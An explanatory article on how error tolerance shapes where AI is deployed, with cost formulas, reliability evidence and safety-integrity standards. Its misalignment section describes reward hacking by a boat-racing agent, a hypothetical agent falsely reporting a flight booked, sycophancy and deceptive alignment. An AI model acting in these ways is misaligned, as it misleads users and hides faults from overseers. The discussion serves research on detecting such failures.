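# Error tolerance and AI deployment: where AI is used first and which failures become visible

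## What error tolerance is and what it is said to predict

Error tolerance is how well an application can withstand mistakes. The term comes up in forecasts of where artificial intelligence (AI) will spread. Because AI systems still make mistakes, people are expected to adopt them earlier for work where a few errors are acceptable than for work where an error can kill or ruin someone.

A copywriter asks a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft an advertisement, and a hospital uses the same model to set doses of a blood-thinning drug. If one output in fifty is badly wrong in both places, the copywriter sees that the draft is bad and loses half a minute deleting it. In the hospital, one patient in fifty gets a wrong dose, the nurse may have no reason to doubt the number, and the first sign of trouble may be a haemorrhage. A buyer therefore cannot judge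 from the error rate alone whether the model is good enough.

### What makes an application tolerant

Cost per error is the average loss, in money or harm, from one mistake that nobody catches in time. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), an analysis of trade-offs in generative AI, lists marketing copy, first drafts of code and brainstorming among the uses where this cost is low. It draws on an older map by Dhar that plots cost per mistake against predictability. Broad labels such as "work" are a poor guide to the cost because, as the survey study *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) acknowledges, "work" covers surgeons and air-traffic controllers as well as office workers drafting internal messages. Even within one task, the cost can depend on the direction of the mistake. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) describes a financial firm that screens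 names against a reference list, where a false match wastes some staff time but a missed match is a regulatory incident.

Whether someone notices a mistake in time depends on both the person checking and the information the system provides. Ahuja tested four models on six document tasks from regulated finance, with three set-ups for each. Of the 72 combinations, 57 got everything right in a single run on a single case, which is roughly what a manager sees at a demonstration. Only 32 met a production standard that required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, the same answer every time, citations that occur in the source, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Inaccuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures among combinations that had passed the single run, so accuracy still mattered most. But reviewers had to read everything from a tool that stated no confidence,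 whereas they could skip about half the output of one that had to cite its sources and state its confidence, with the remaining errors kept within 1% in 17 of 20 trials. The standard is one practitioner's and most of the documents were synthetic, so the exact shares may not apply to other firms.

Checking an AI system's output sometimes takes as long as doing the work without it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, describes evidence that has grown from one dashboard video to twelve streams of footage. To make sure that an AI system had missed nothing decisive, a lawyer would have to watch all the footage that the system was meant to save them from watching.

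Noticing a mistake helps less if nobody can undo it. An editor can withdraw an advertisement that contains an error, but a wrongly prescribed drug stays in the patient's blood after the doctor notices. Companies can design systems to make mistakes easier to undo, for example by building software that holds a payment for a day before releasing it.

Tolerance for error also depends on who bears the consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries in which American companies once competed by cutting back on safety, because they could leave other people to bear the consequences of accidents. In the same medical use of AI, a patient can have little tolerance for error while the company that sells the product has quite a lot. A forecast of adoption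 should use the tolerance of whoever decides to deploy the product.

The last part is the incumbent error rate, which is how often the person or system that AI would assist or replace makes the same kind of mistake. If the hospital's staff got one dose in twenty wrong, a model that erred once in fifty would be an improvement, even if some of its errors still caused haemorrhages. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), argued that advertisement targeting, fraud detection and weather forecasting never needed perfect accuracy, only better accuracy than the existing method, and that people tolerate a good deal of error even in medicine. They added that people hold consumer products to a different standard because they expect software to work the same way every time. The incumbent that people compare AI with therefore depends partly on what they are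 used to.

### Any use, reviewed use and unattended use

A sector can be an early or late adopter of AI depending on which kind of use one counts. A count of any use includes every worker who has AI do anything. Reviewed use means that a person checks the output before it takes effect, and unattended use means that nobody does.

Published figures on doctors' use of AI vary widely. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, though that majority includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, cites a study in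 which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One of its writers, a doctor, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking the model to check it for red flags. The two figures come from different surveys, and both are old by the standards of the field. Neither measures unattended use, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion or a check for red flags still makes the decision.

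Aviation has the same split over a longer period. *The Forces That Shape AI's Uneven Progress*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that autopilots have been standard since the 1980s and can land an aircraft in poor visibility, yet two pilots still sit in the cockpit. It adds that the European Union's aviation regulator expects no fully autonomous airliners until after 2050.

The difference between reviewed and unattended use can be measured in AI agents, which carry out actions as well as producing text. The software firm Cosmic relays figures from the AI company Anthropic, in which 73% of the actions by Anthropic's agents appeared to have a person in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% may include actions that nobody reviewed in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who has to approve every decision tends either to approve without really checking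 or to lose out to a competitor who skips the step.

### The adoption claim

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a well-known short version of the claim that error-tolerant applications adopt AI first. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021), he wrote that just about every successful deployment either has a person somewhere in the loop or is one where "the cost of failure, should the system blunder, is very low".

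This claim is about which deployments succeed. It predicts the order of adoption only if we also assume that organisations mostly try, or at least keep, what works. Only one of its two conditions has to hold, so widespread use of AI in a hospital doesn't refute it as long as doctors check the output. The "person in the loop" can also be read broadly. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, a restatement on his own site, Brooks allows that this may be the person the system is helping, which would cover nearly every conversation with a chatbot.

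Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from diffusion, the process by which use spreads through society. They argue that safety concerns slow the later stages wherever mistakes have grave consequences. Complex models are hard to test for every condition they will meet, so developers have to learn from real-world use, which they can expand only gradually where errors could do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could play itself millions of times in a few hours, while a similar loop of use, data and improvement took more than two decades for self-driving cars. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also enforce this caution.

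Their main evidence is a list of about 50 applications in which software predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most of these used regression and other decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern language-model methods. The list shows that advanced methods were slow to reach consequential decisions. It is weaker evidence about the order in which fields adopt AI, because the essay also reports slow diffusion outside safety-critical work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

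The AI Futures Project objects that the list is outdated because it reflects the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy, install and approve a dedicated tool. Doctors and lawyers now use chatbots, often without asking their institution, so on this view the pace of adoption depends more on the most aggressive users and less on cautious institutions. This is a strong objection to forecasts about whether AI is used at all, but a much weaker one to forecasts about unattended use, for which somebody still has to connect the model to the prescription system and switch off the approval step.

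In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), authors from both sides agreed that AI would be reliable enough to be useful where a person can reasonably verify the work, but might still be unfit for high-assurance settings in 2029. Neither side meant the diffusion argument to cover criminals. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, points out that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its workflows.

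### Misalignment, plain error and what people get to see

A second claim, here called the visibility claim, builds on the adoption claim: the order in which applications adopt AI determines which kinds of misalignment people notice, and when. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, whereas a plain error results from a lack of ability.

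Narayanan and Kapoor describe one case of plain error and one of misalignment. The error was in a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is information that isn't available when a prediction would be useful. Without that information, the tool was bad at spotting sepsis. The misaligned system was an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of heading for the finish line. It was good at earning the reward its designers had set, but they had rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure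 without doing the intended work. The two kinds of failure are less distinct than these cases suggest, because the sepsis tool had also scored well in a way that nobody wanted.

One incident can involve both error and misalignment. The Asterisk statement describes a hypothetical agent that gets lost on an airline's website, fails to book a flight and then reports the booking as done. Failing to book is a plain error, but the false report is closer to misalignment, and it hides the error until the traveller looks for a ticket.

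A failure becomes publicly known only if someone notices it, traces it to the AI system and reports it outside the organisation where it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually tie a crash to a product and the maker's reputation suffers at once, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms have done. Minor errors can also stay unknown because nobody bothers to report them, as when a copywriter deletes a bad draft.

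The optimistic form of the visibility claim is that early, low-stakes use screens out faulty systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone gives it consequential decisions, and that a system that takes commands too literally would fail in those settings. Their example is a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provides some support for this argument. It behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had apparently not foreseen, and the public found the fault in an application where it did limited damage.

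The filter should work well on faults that are frequent and unpleasant. It works less well on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests, because the person best placed to complain is enjoying it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that some of the harm from sycophantic chatbots surprised most observers. The filter has the most trouble with a system that behaves well while the stakes are low and badly once it has power, a problem called deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem for developers to address in testing and throughout deployment. Yet they also signed the Asterisk statement, which says that AI systems are expected to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. If testing misses these problems, people have to catch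 them in low-stakes everyday use, where they have the least reason to look.

### Rival explanations of the order

Programmers took up AI early. Software engineering makes up 49.7% of agents' actions, according to Anthropic figures reported by Cosmic. Error tolerance can explain this, since tests catch many bugs and developers can restore an earlier version. But many other explanations also fit, which makes it hard to test the claim with this example.

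One rival explanation is exposure, an estimate of how much of a job AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Anthropic (2025), in its *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs dominated usage among its business customers, even though they cost over 50% more than sales tasks. The report suggests that businesses use AI where the models are capable and the work is valuable. Another explanation is digitisation, because AI can be of little help when information is on paper or in people's heads, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor say much organisational knowledge is. Firm size also matters because someone has to pay to fit a general system to a particular job, and Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that whether this expense is worthwhile depends on performance needs and scale. Skills matter too, and AI laboratories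 have more of them than most employers.

Regulation is the hardest rival explanation to separate from error tolerance, because legislators tend to regulate work in which errors have serious consequences. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East expects cargo and military aircraft to fly without pilots well before airliners do. Its reasons include lighter rules, less demand from passengers for a human presence and fewer difficult judgement calls. These all change together when an aircraft carries no passengers, so the example is not clean evidence for the effect of error tolerance.

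Inertia may account for much of the remaining delay. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), says software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, even though a copy costs nothing to make. For example, the free operating system Linux dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Such a delay would hold back both uses that tolerate errors and uses that don't.

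### What would count against each claim

The adoption claim would be doubtful if organisations adopted AI at about the same time for uses that differ in error tolerance but match on exposure, digitisation, firm size, skills and regulation. Useful comparisons include cases where error tolerance and these other factors predict different adoption times. In radiology, for example, digital images favour early adoption, but the serious harm from a missed tumour favours later adoption. In small shops, many errors do little harm, which favours early adoption, but staff and software are scarce.

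Early use of AI in medicine is compatible with the claim if people review the output. Early unattended use would be strong evidence against it if the errors were serious, hard to notice and impossible to undo, the people AI replaced had made fewer of them, and the deployer bore the consequences. An investigator has to establish beforehand whether those last two conditions hold. Otherwise a defender of the claim can explain away any counterexample by deciding afterwards that someone else must have borne the consequences, or that the people AI replaced must have made more errors.

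A kind of misalignment that appeared in high-stakes work after going unseen through years of low-stakes use would count against the filter form of the visibility claim. The broader form, which is only that the order of deployment shapes what people see, would fail if the same kinds of misalignment appeared in the same proportions regardless of how serious an error would be, or if laboratory tests had revealed most kinds before any customer encountered them. A lack of reports settles little in either case, because failures can occur without anyone tracing them to an AI system.

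## Theory: when an unreliable system is worth using

Suppose an organisation is deciding whether to hand a task from its staff to an AI system. The switch saves an amount B per task in wages and time. An error that nobody catches costs L on average. The staff make such errors at a rate h, the incumbent error rate, and the AI system makes them at a rate p. If the staff keep the task, uncaught errors cost hL per task. With unattended use they cost pL, but the organisation saves B. Unattended use therefore pays when pL − B is less than hL, which rearranges to:

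p < h + B/L

The organisation can accept an error rate that exceeds its staff's by up to B/L, because the savings cover the extra losses. This margin shrinks as errors get more expensive.

In an invented example, AI saves the hospital $20 per dose, each uncaught error costs $100,000, and staff get one dose in 1,000 wrong. The saving is 0.02% of the cost of an error, so unattended use pays if the AI's error rate is below 0.12%, which is the staff's 0.1% plus 0.02%. An advertising agency also saves $20 per task, but an uncaught error costs it $50 and its copywriters err 5% of the time. The saving is 40% of the cost of an error, so the agency's limit is 45%.

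That 45% looks absurd because an agency that published so many bad advertisements would lose its clients. The formula treats L as fixed, but the hundredth error may cost far more than the first. It also uses only averages, so it leaves out the risk that a single loss bankrupts a small firm.

### When review is worth its cost

Now suppose a reviewer checks each output at a cost of c, catches a share d of the errors, and spends r on repairing each one. An AI error then costs dr + (1 − d)L on average instead of L, and reviewed use pays when:

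B − c + hL > p[dr + (1 − d)L]

If the hospital's reviewer costs $5 per dose, catches 95% of errors and spends $10 on each repair, the left side comes to $115 and the bracket to about $5,010. The limit on the error rate is then about 2.3%, nineteen times the limit without review. A model that errs on one dose in 50 would be barely worth using with review. Without review, its errors would cost $2,000 per dose, compared with $100 for staff errors.

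An organisation that has adopted the system still has to decide whether to keep the reviewer. Review is worth its cost when pd(L − r) is greater than c. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for single fields in financial documents. It follows that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because the fields differ in what an error costs and how well reviewers catch it. With the same review figures for both examples, the limits are:

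| | Dose | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per uncaught error | $100,000 | $50 |
| Incumbent error rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Unattended use beats the staff if AI errs on fewer than | 0.12% | 45% |
| Reviewed use beats the staff if AI errs on fewer than | 2.3% | no limit |
| Review is worth its cost if AI errs on more than | 0.005% | 13% |

The hospital has reason to keep its reviewer until the AI makes only one error in about 19,000 doses, long after the AI alone would have outperformed the staff. On these figures, the harm an error can do delays unattended use much more than it delays reviewed use.

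The hospital's result depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches. If that share falls from 95% to 90%, the limit for reviewed use halves to about 1.15%, and the model that errs once in 50 no longer qualifies. Halving the cost of review would raise the limit only from 2.30% to 2.35%.

The share of errors that reviewers catch also varies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming is a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. It cites an experiment in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. If so, reviewers will be least careful where errors seem minor, which does little harm unless they have misjudged the consequences.

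Some checks also cannot detect certain kinds of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags mistakes in American food-assistance payments for people to correct. Raising the share of detectable errors that the system flagged from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the error target through AI-flagged review alone only from 17 to 21. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought the number to 27, because people could find kinds of error that the system could not detect.

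The person who decides how carefully to check an AI's work may not bear the full loss from its errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort to spend checking the result. In their illustrative case, the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who delegates, catches every AI error and redoes those tasks would succeed 91% of the time, while one who checks nothing would succeed 65% of the time. The worker has to catch and redo about 38% of the AI's errors to do as well as they would alone. But the worker's loss from a failure is half the institution's, so the worker may sensibly skip checks that the institution would want. The model also predicts that a slight difference in skill at checking can change a worker's best choice from doing all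 the work by hand to delegating all of it.

A hospital can face the same temptation. Suppose its AI errs on 0.04% of doses, and those errors cost $40 per dose without review. With review, the total cost falls to about $7 per dose, including the review itself and the errors it misses. But if the hospital pays for review while patients and insurers bear nine tenths of the losses from errors, its own costs are $4 without review and $5.20 with it, so it saves money by dismissing the reviewer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this to become common in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as AI agents take on work that is expensive for people to check. Firms would keep the gains from unverified use and leave much of the risk to others.

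### How costly errors can speed adoption

The gain from unattended use is B + (h − p)L per task. A larger L reduces this gain if the AI errs more often than the staff and increases it if the AI errs less often. Suppose the dosing system errs on 0.05% of doses, half the staff's rate. The hospital gains $70 per dose, $20 in savings plus $50 in avoided harm. If each error cost $1 million, it would gain $520 per dose. The adoption claim therefore assumes that AI makes more mistakes than the people or systems it replaces. Where AI makes fewer, the applications with the costliest errors have the most to gain from adopting it early.

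They may still wait because a low error rate takes longer to establish. The hospital would need about 3,000 doses in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the system erred on fewer than one in 1,000, and about 57,000 to be equally confident that the reviewer was unnecessary. An agency can find out from a few dozen drafts whether its system's error rate is safely below 45%.

In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, the information-systems professor Vasant Dhar (2016) plotted decision problems on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current systems perform. A coin toss is at one end, and highly structured problems, which for Dhar included driving, are near the other. The vertical axis is cost per error. An upward-sloping line, the automation frontier, separates decisions that machines can make alone from those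 that still need people, so problems with a higher cost per error must be more predictable to be automated. Dhar put online advertising and high-frequency trading on the automated side. He put diabetes prediction on the human side because even the best systems raised too many false alarms and missed too many cases.

A problem's position on the map can change. Better data and algorithms make problems more predictable, regulation raises the cost of an error, and limits on liability lower it. Because regulation is part of the cost of an error in Dhar's account, it is even harder to treat regulation as a rival explanation for late adoption.

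The break-even formula gives a similar frontier but explicitly includes the incumbent's error rate, h. However costly errors become, the acceptable error rate never falls below h. For example, Dhar placed long-term investing close to the coin toss because people typically do no better than chance at it. A machine that also did no better than chance would perform as well as they do, and it would be cheaper.

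AI errors may be rarer than human errors but more harmful, a possibility the simple formula leaves out. Dhar expected machines to learn to drive much more safely than people on average, but worried that the outcome could be much worse in situations a machine meets for the first time. If the dosing system made half as many errors as the staff but each cost $300,000, its errors would cost $150 per dose against the staff's $100, and the $20 saving would not cover the difference.

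### Errors over many steps

In these formulas, p is the chance that the finished output is wrong. For an agent that takes many steps, p can be far higher than the chance of an error at any one step. If errors are independent and a single error spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get 100 steps right only 37% of the time. That rises to 90% if each step goes right 99.9% of the time, and to 99% at 99.99%. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent making advertisements would exceed the 45% limit at the sixtieth step, while an agent setting doses would exceed its 0.12% limit at the first. Longer tasks usually save more money, which raises the limit, but when L is large the saving has to grow enormously to raise it much.

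Errors spoil fewer tasks when they cluster on the same ones. Suppose the agent errs at 10% of steps on a tenth of its tasks and makes no errors on the rest. The average is still 1% per step, but about 90% of tasks finish correctly.

Checking catches fewer errors when the reviewers' mistakes are correlated. Two independent reviewers who each miss 5% of errors will both miss only 0.25% of them, but if they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. Ahuja's tests on financial documents offer some support. When a tool checked its own output against the source and corrected it, the work took 2.3 times as long as without this step, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

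Correcting errors midway makes long tasks much more likely to succeed. If a check after each step catches and repairs 90% of errors before they spread, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and 100-step tasks succeed 90% of the time instead of 37%. A coding agent can often work this way, but an agent that sends payments or gives drugs has fewer chances to undo a mistake.

### Checking time and judgement in economic models

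Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, model a firm whose junior workers handle easier problems and consult experts about the rest. AI takes over the easiest tasks, and the firm has workers validate every output because an uncaught error could cost far more than the task is worth. If doing a task by hand takes one unit of time, the firm should adopt the AI when:

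p < (1 − checking time) / rework time

This is the reviewed-use formula for a reviewer who catches everything and staff who leave no errors. If checking takes half as long as doing the task and rework takes 0.8 times as long, the firm can accept an AI error rate of up to 62.5%. The acceptable error rate has a limit only if checking and rework together take longer than doing the task by hand, as the researchers assume. The advertisement in the table above has no limit because $5 for checking and $10 for repair total less than the $20 saving.

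Xu and colleagues' condition leaves out the loss from an uncaught error, because reviewers in their model catch every error. The model therefore can't show whether errors that cause large losses delay adoption, but it does show how the difficulty of the work can delay it. A worker has to understand a task to validate the AI's output. When a firm uses AI for tasks beyond what its junior workers could do, it has to hire more knowledgeable people, and the error rate it can accept falls. Xu and colleagues also cite a result by Bastani and Cachon that keeping people vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. People may therefore review a more accurate AI system less carefully.

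*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) seems to contradict the adoption claim more directly. It simulates the costs and savings of using language models in security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible cyberattacks. Most set-ups lost money. Accuracy and the degree of automation mattered most, and the cost of errors mattered less. With low uncertainty, full autonomy raised the capital spending that the most accurate models could justify from about 10% of baseline operating costs to between 80% and 90%. Removing the penalty for rework raised it only to 20%. But the simulation counts the cost of errors as the time analysts spend redoing the work, and it holds the quality of the final output at the human level. In the notation above, it varies r and leaves out L, so a missed intrusion could still be decisive for a real company.

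The effort needed to check output may also explain early adoption better than the harm errors cause. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. Ahuja similarly concludes that in regulated firms, a tool is worth using even if people review all its output, provided that checking is much quicker than producing the work, but not if checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

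Most familiar examples cannot show whether AI is used first where mistakes do little harm or where they are quick to check, because tasks such as writing slogans meet both conditions. Tasks that meet only one would be a better test. A pharmacist can quickly compare a proposed dose with a reference table, but a mistake could kill. Checking a summary of a thousand-page archive for an internal newsletter takes days, even though a mistake hardly matters. If pharmacists began using AI with human review before the newsletter's writers did, that would favour checking time as the explanation.

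Users also differ in how well they know a system's weak spots. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers a user who must decide whether to rely on AI before learning if a task falls in one of those weak spots. This user adopts the system only when its average reliability passes a threshold. Someone who could recognise the weak spots could benefit from the system before it reaches that threshold, by using it only for other tasks. This would favour early adoption by experts, even in fields where errors have serious consequences.

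All these calculations require knowing how much harm an error would do. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) distinguishes prediction, which is estimating what situation a decision-maker is in, from judgement, which is working out what each action would be worth in that situation. A bank's software can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but to act on the estimate, the bank also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and by approving a thief.

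In their model, a safe action always pays the same, while a risky one may pay more or less depending on the situation. Suppose the safe action pays $10 and the risky one pays either $14 or nothing, with even odds in each of two situations, one of which arises 60% of the time. A person with perfect prediction alone knows the situation but not the payoffs, so they still play safe and get $10. A person with perfect, effortless judgement alone knows the payoffs in each situation but not which one has arisen. They take the risk only when it would pay $14 in both, which raises the average to $11. With both prediction and judgement, the average is $12. Better prediction usually makes judgement more valuable, because people can concentrate on the situation that has arisen. The two become substitutes when judgement is so easy that people would have worked out the payoffs in both situations anyway.

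Agrawal and colleagues speculate that, as a result, the order in which situations are automated depends on how often they arise. People learn the best action for common situations and can program it. For the rarest and least predictable situations, nobody knows a better action than a safe default, which a machine can also apply. People would keep the cases in between, where prediction is possible but the right response still takes thought. In this scheme, even situations where errors are serious can be automated if a safe default exists. A payment system can refuse a strange transaction, but a doctor treating strange symptoms may have no safe option.

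### How many failures anyone records

The number of failures that become public depends on more than how often AI fails:

recorded failures = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Here, noticing a failure includes tracing it to the AI system. Suppose people use a writing assistant a million times and it fails once in every 10,000 uses. If they notice and report 1% of the 100 failures, there is one record. If a medical system fails at the same rate over 10,000 uses and every failure is noticed and reported, there is also one record. Someone who divided records by uses would conclude that the medical system was a hundred times more dangerous.

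The seriousness of errors can affect every part of this formula. People use a system more widely when its errors are minor, but they have little reason to report them. Serious errors restrict use and attract reviewers, who notice more failures. However, a reviewer who fixes a bad output before it takes effect may also leave no public record. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, a 95% chance of at least one record requires about 30,000 uses if people report every failure, but three million if they report 1% of them. Early low-stakes use therefore reveals rare faults only if it is extensive enough to make up for poor reporting.

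Some kinds of failure are also easier to notice than others. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong price in one conversation in 1,000 and harmfully flatters a user equally often. If users recognise half of the wrong prices but only 1% of the flattery, and are equally likely to report either once they recognise it, the records will show fifty pricing errors for each case of flattery. Sycophancy would then look like a minor problem. Deceptive alignment would not appear in the records at all, because it would cause no failures in low-stakes use.

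### Low stakes and retraining

In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a more formal account of why low stakes make misalignment manageable. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care mainly about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system behaves badly in a new situation, developers can retrain it on the new data before the damage adds up. They don't need to foresee every difficult case, so their main remaining task is to find a good training objective.

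Christiano aims to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, to roughly ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The average shortfall per decision is about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If at most $50 depends on each decision and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, the average shortfall over a million decisions is about $5, ignoring a constant that the formula leaves unspecified. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to about 50 cents. If at most $100,000 depends on each decision, the average over a million decisions is about $10,000.

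A low cost per error is not enough to make an unreliable system worth using, because the delay before retraining matters just as much. The average shortfall drops below ρ only when T exceeds k squared. If a chatbot held a million conversations before each retraining, the bound would be uninformative until it had held a trillion. Real systems may adapt much faster than this worst case, but a product with many users can still do a lot of harm before anyone corrects it. For example, an advertising system that made a $50 error in 2% of a million uses would cost as much as ten $100,000 dosing errors.

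The argument also relies on a training signal that reflects what people want. Developers get no such signal when a copywriter deletes a draft without giving feedback, and they get a misleading one when users rate flattery highly. Retraining on those ratings would make the model more sycophantic. There is also no proof that the usual training method achieves the bound for neural networks. Christiano acknowledges this and relies on the experiments he knew of, which he found broadly consistent with the bound.

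Christiano also says that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, he writes, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". A later commenter on the post considers the low-stakes problem largely solved by existing techniques, though without a formal proof. Even if the commenter is right, those techniques cover only faults that developers can recognise in the data. Christiano's argument supports the idea that early, low-stakes use screens out faulty systems, but mainly for faults that people notice, report and know how to score.

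### Visible problems and the ones that pass

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argued in November 2025 that work on visible safety problems may have low or negative value for preventing catastrophe. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can readily understand from those that are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Dai reasons that leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they can't see. Dai also concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

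The argument is that testing removes more visible faults than hidden ones, and that these fixes then lead to wider use. Suppose a system has ten visible and ten hidden faults, and testing removes nine of the visible ones and one of the hidden ones. Hidden faults rise from half of the total to nine tenths, but the total falls from twenty to ten. The fixes do harm only if they lead to much more use. If a hidden fault causes one failure in 10,000 uses and the fixes persuade a company to expand from 10,000 uses to a million, the expected number of failures from that fault rises from one to 100. If 1% of failures are noticed and reported, the public record would show only one of those 100.

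Commenters on the post doubted that visible problems delay releases. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another observed that companies have rushed out software ever since they could fix it over the internet, because they treat users as early testers. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay releases. That makes the argument easier to defend, but it may then cover few problems. Dai's examples include a model that expresses a desire for human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons, which would embarrass a company even in a low-stakes product.

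Dai also attributes to Christiano the counterargument that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can solve obscure ones. Aligning current models could teach them skills they will need for more capable systems. Whether a fix does net good then depends on how much researchers learn from it and how much it speeds up release. Neither the post nor its comments measure these effects, which would require records of what companies knew before each release and why they went ahead.

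Some of the problems that concern Dai would not appear in an incident record. A follow-up list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety constraints, along with many philosophical questions. Users of a low-stakes product could not report these as faults, because they are not failures of any particular output.

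## Engineering standards and the measured reliability of AI

The hospital and the advertising agency each worked out an acceptable error rate from their own costs. Makers of airliners and refinery emergency shutdown systems have less freedom, because a failure of their products can kill people who had no say in setting the rate. They work to published standards, which allow lower failure rates where a failure could do more harm. These standards predate language models by decades, and they quantify how differently engineers treat applications with different error tolerances.

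### How severity sets the limit

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal equipment, lists related standards for cars, railways, medical devices and other fields. IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, which are specific protective actions such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail. The limit is a probability of failing when needed for functions needed less than once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for those needed more often or continuously. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists the probability limits, and Pilz's *IEC 62061* gives the same hourly limits for SIL 1 to 3 in machinery.

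| Application | Grade | Failures must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial safety function | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands, or 1 per 100,000 hours |
| | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands, or 1 per million hours |
| | SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands, or 1 per 10 million hours |
| | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands, or 1 per 100 million hours |
| Car electronics (ISO 26262) | ASIL B and C | 1 per 10 million hours |
| | ASIL D | 1 per 100 million hours |
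| Airliner systems | Major | 1 per 100,000 flight hours |
| | Hazardous | 1 per 10 million flight hours |
| | Catastrophic | 1 per billion flight hours |
| Web service with a 99.9% target | none | 1 in 1,000 requests |

The level depends on how often the danger arises and how often people can tolerate the harm. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers calculate the allowed probability of failure from these two rates. Suppose the pressure in a vessel gets too high once every five years. If a burst would kill workers, and the company can tolerate one burst in 10,000 years, the shutdown may fail only once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3. If a burst would only ruin equipment, and the company can tolerate one in 100 years, the shutdown may fail once in every 20 times, which requires only SIL 1.

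Regulators set some of the tolerable rates. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for members of the public, who did not choose the job.

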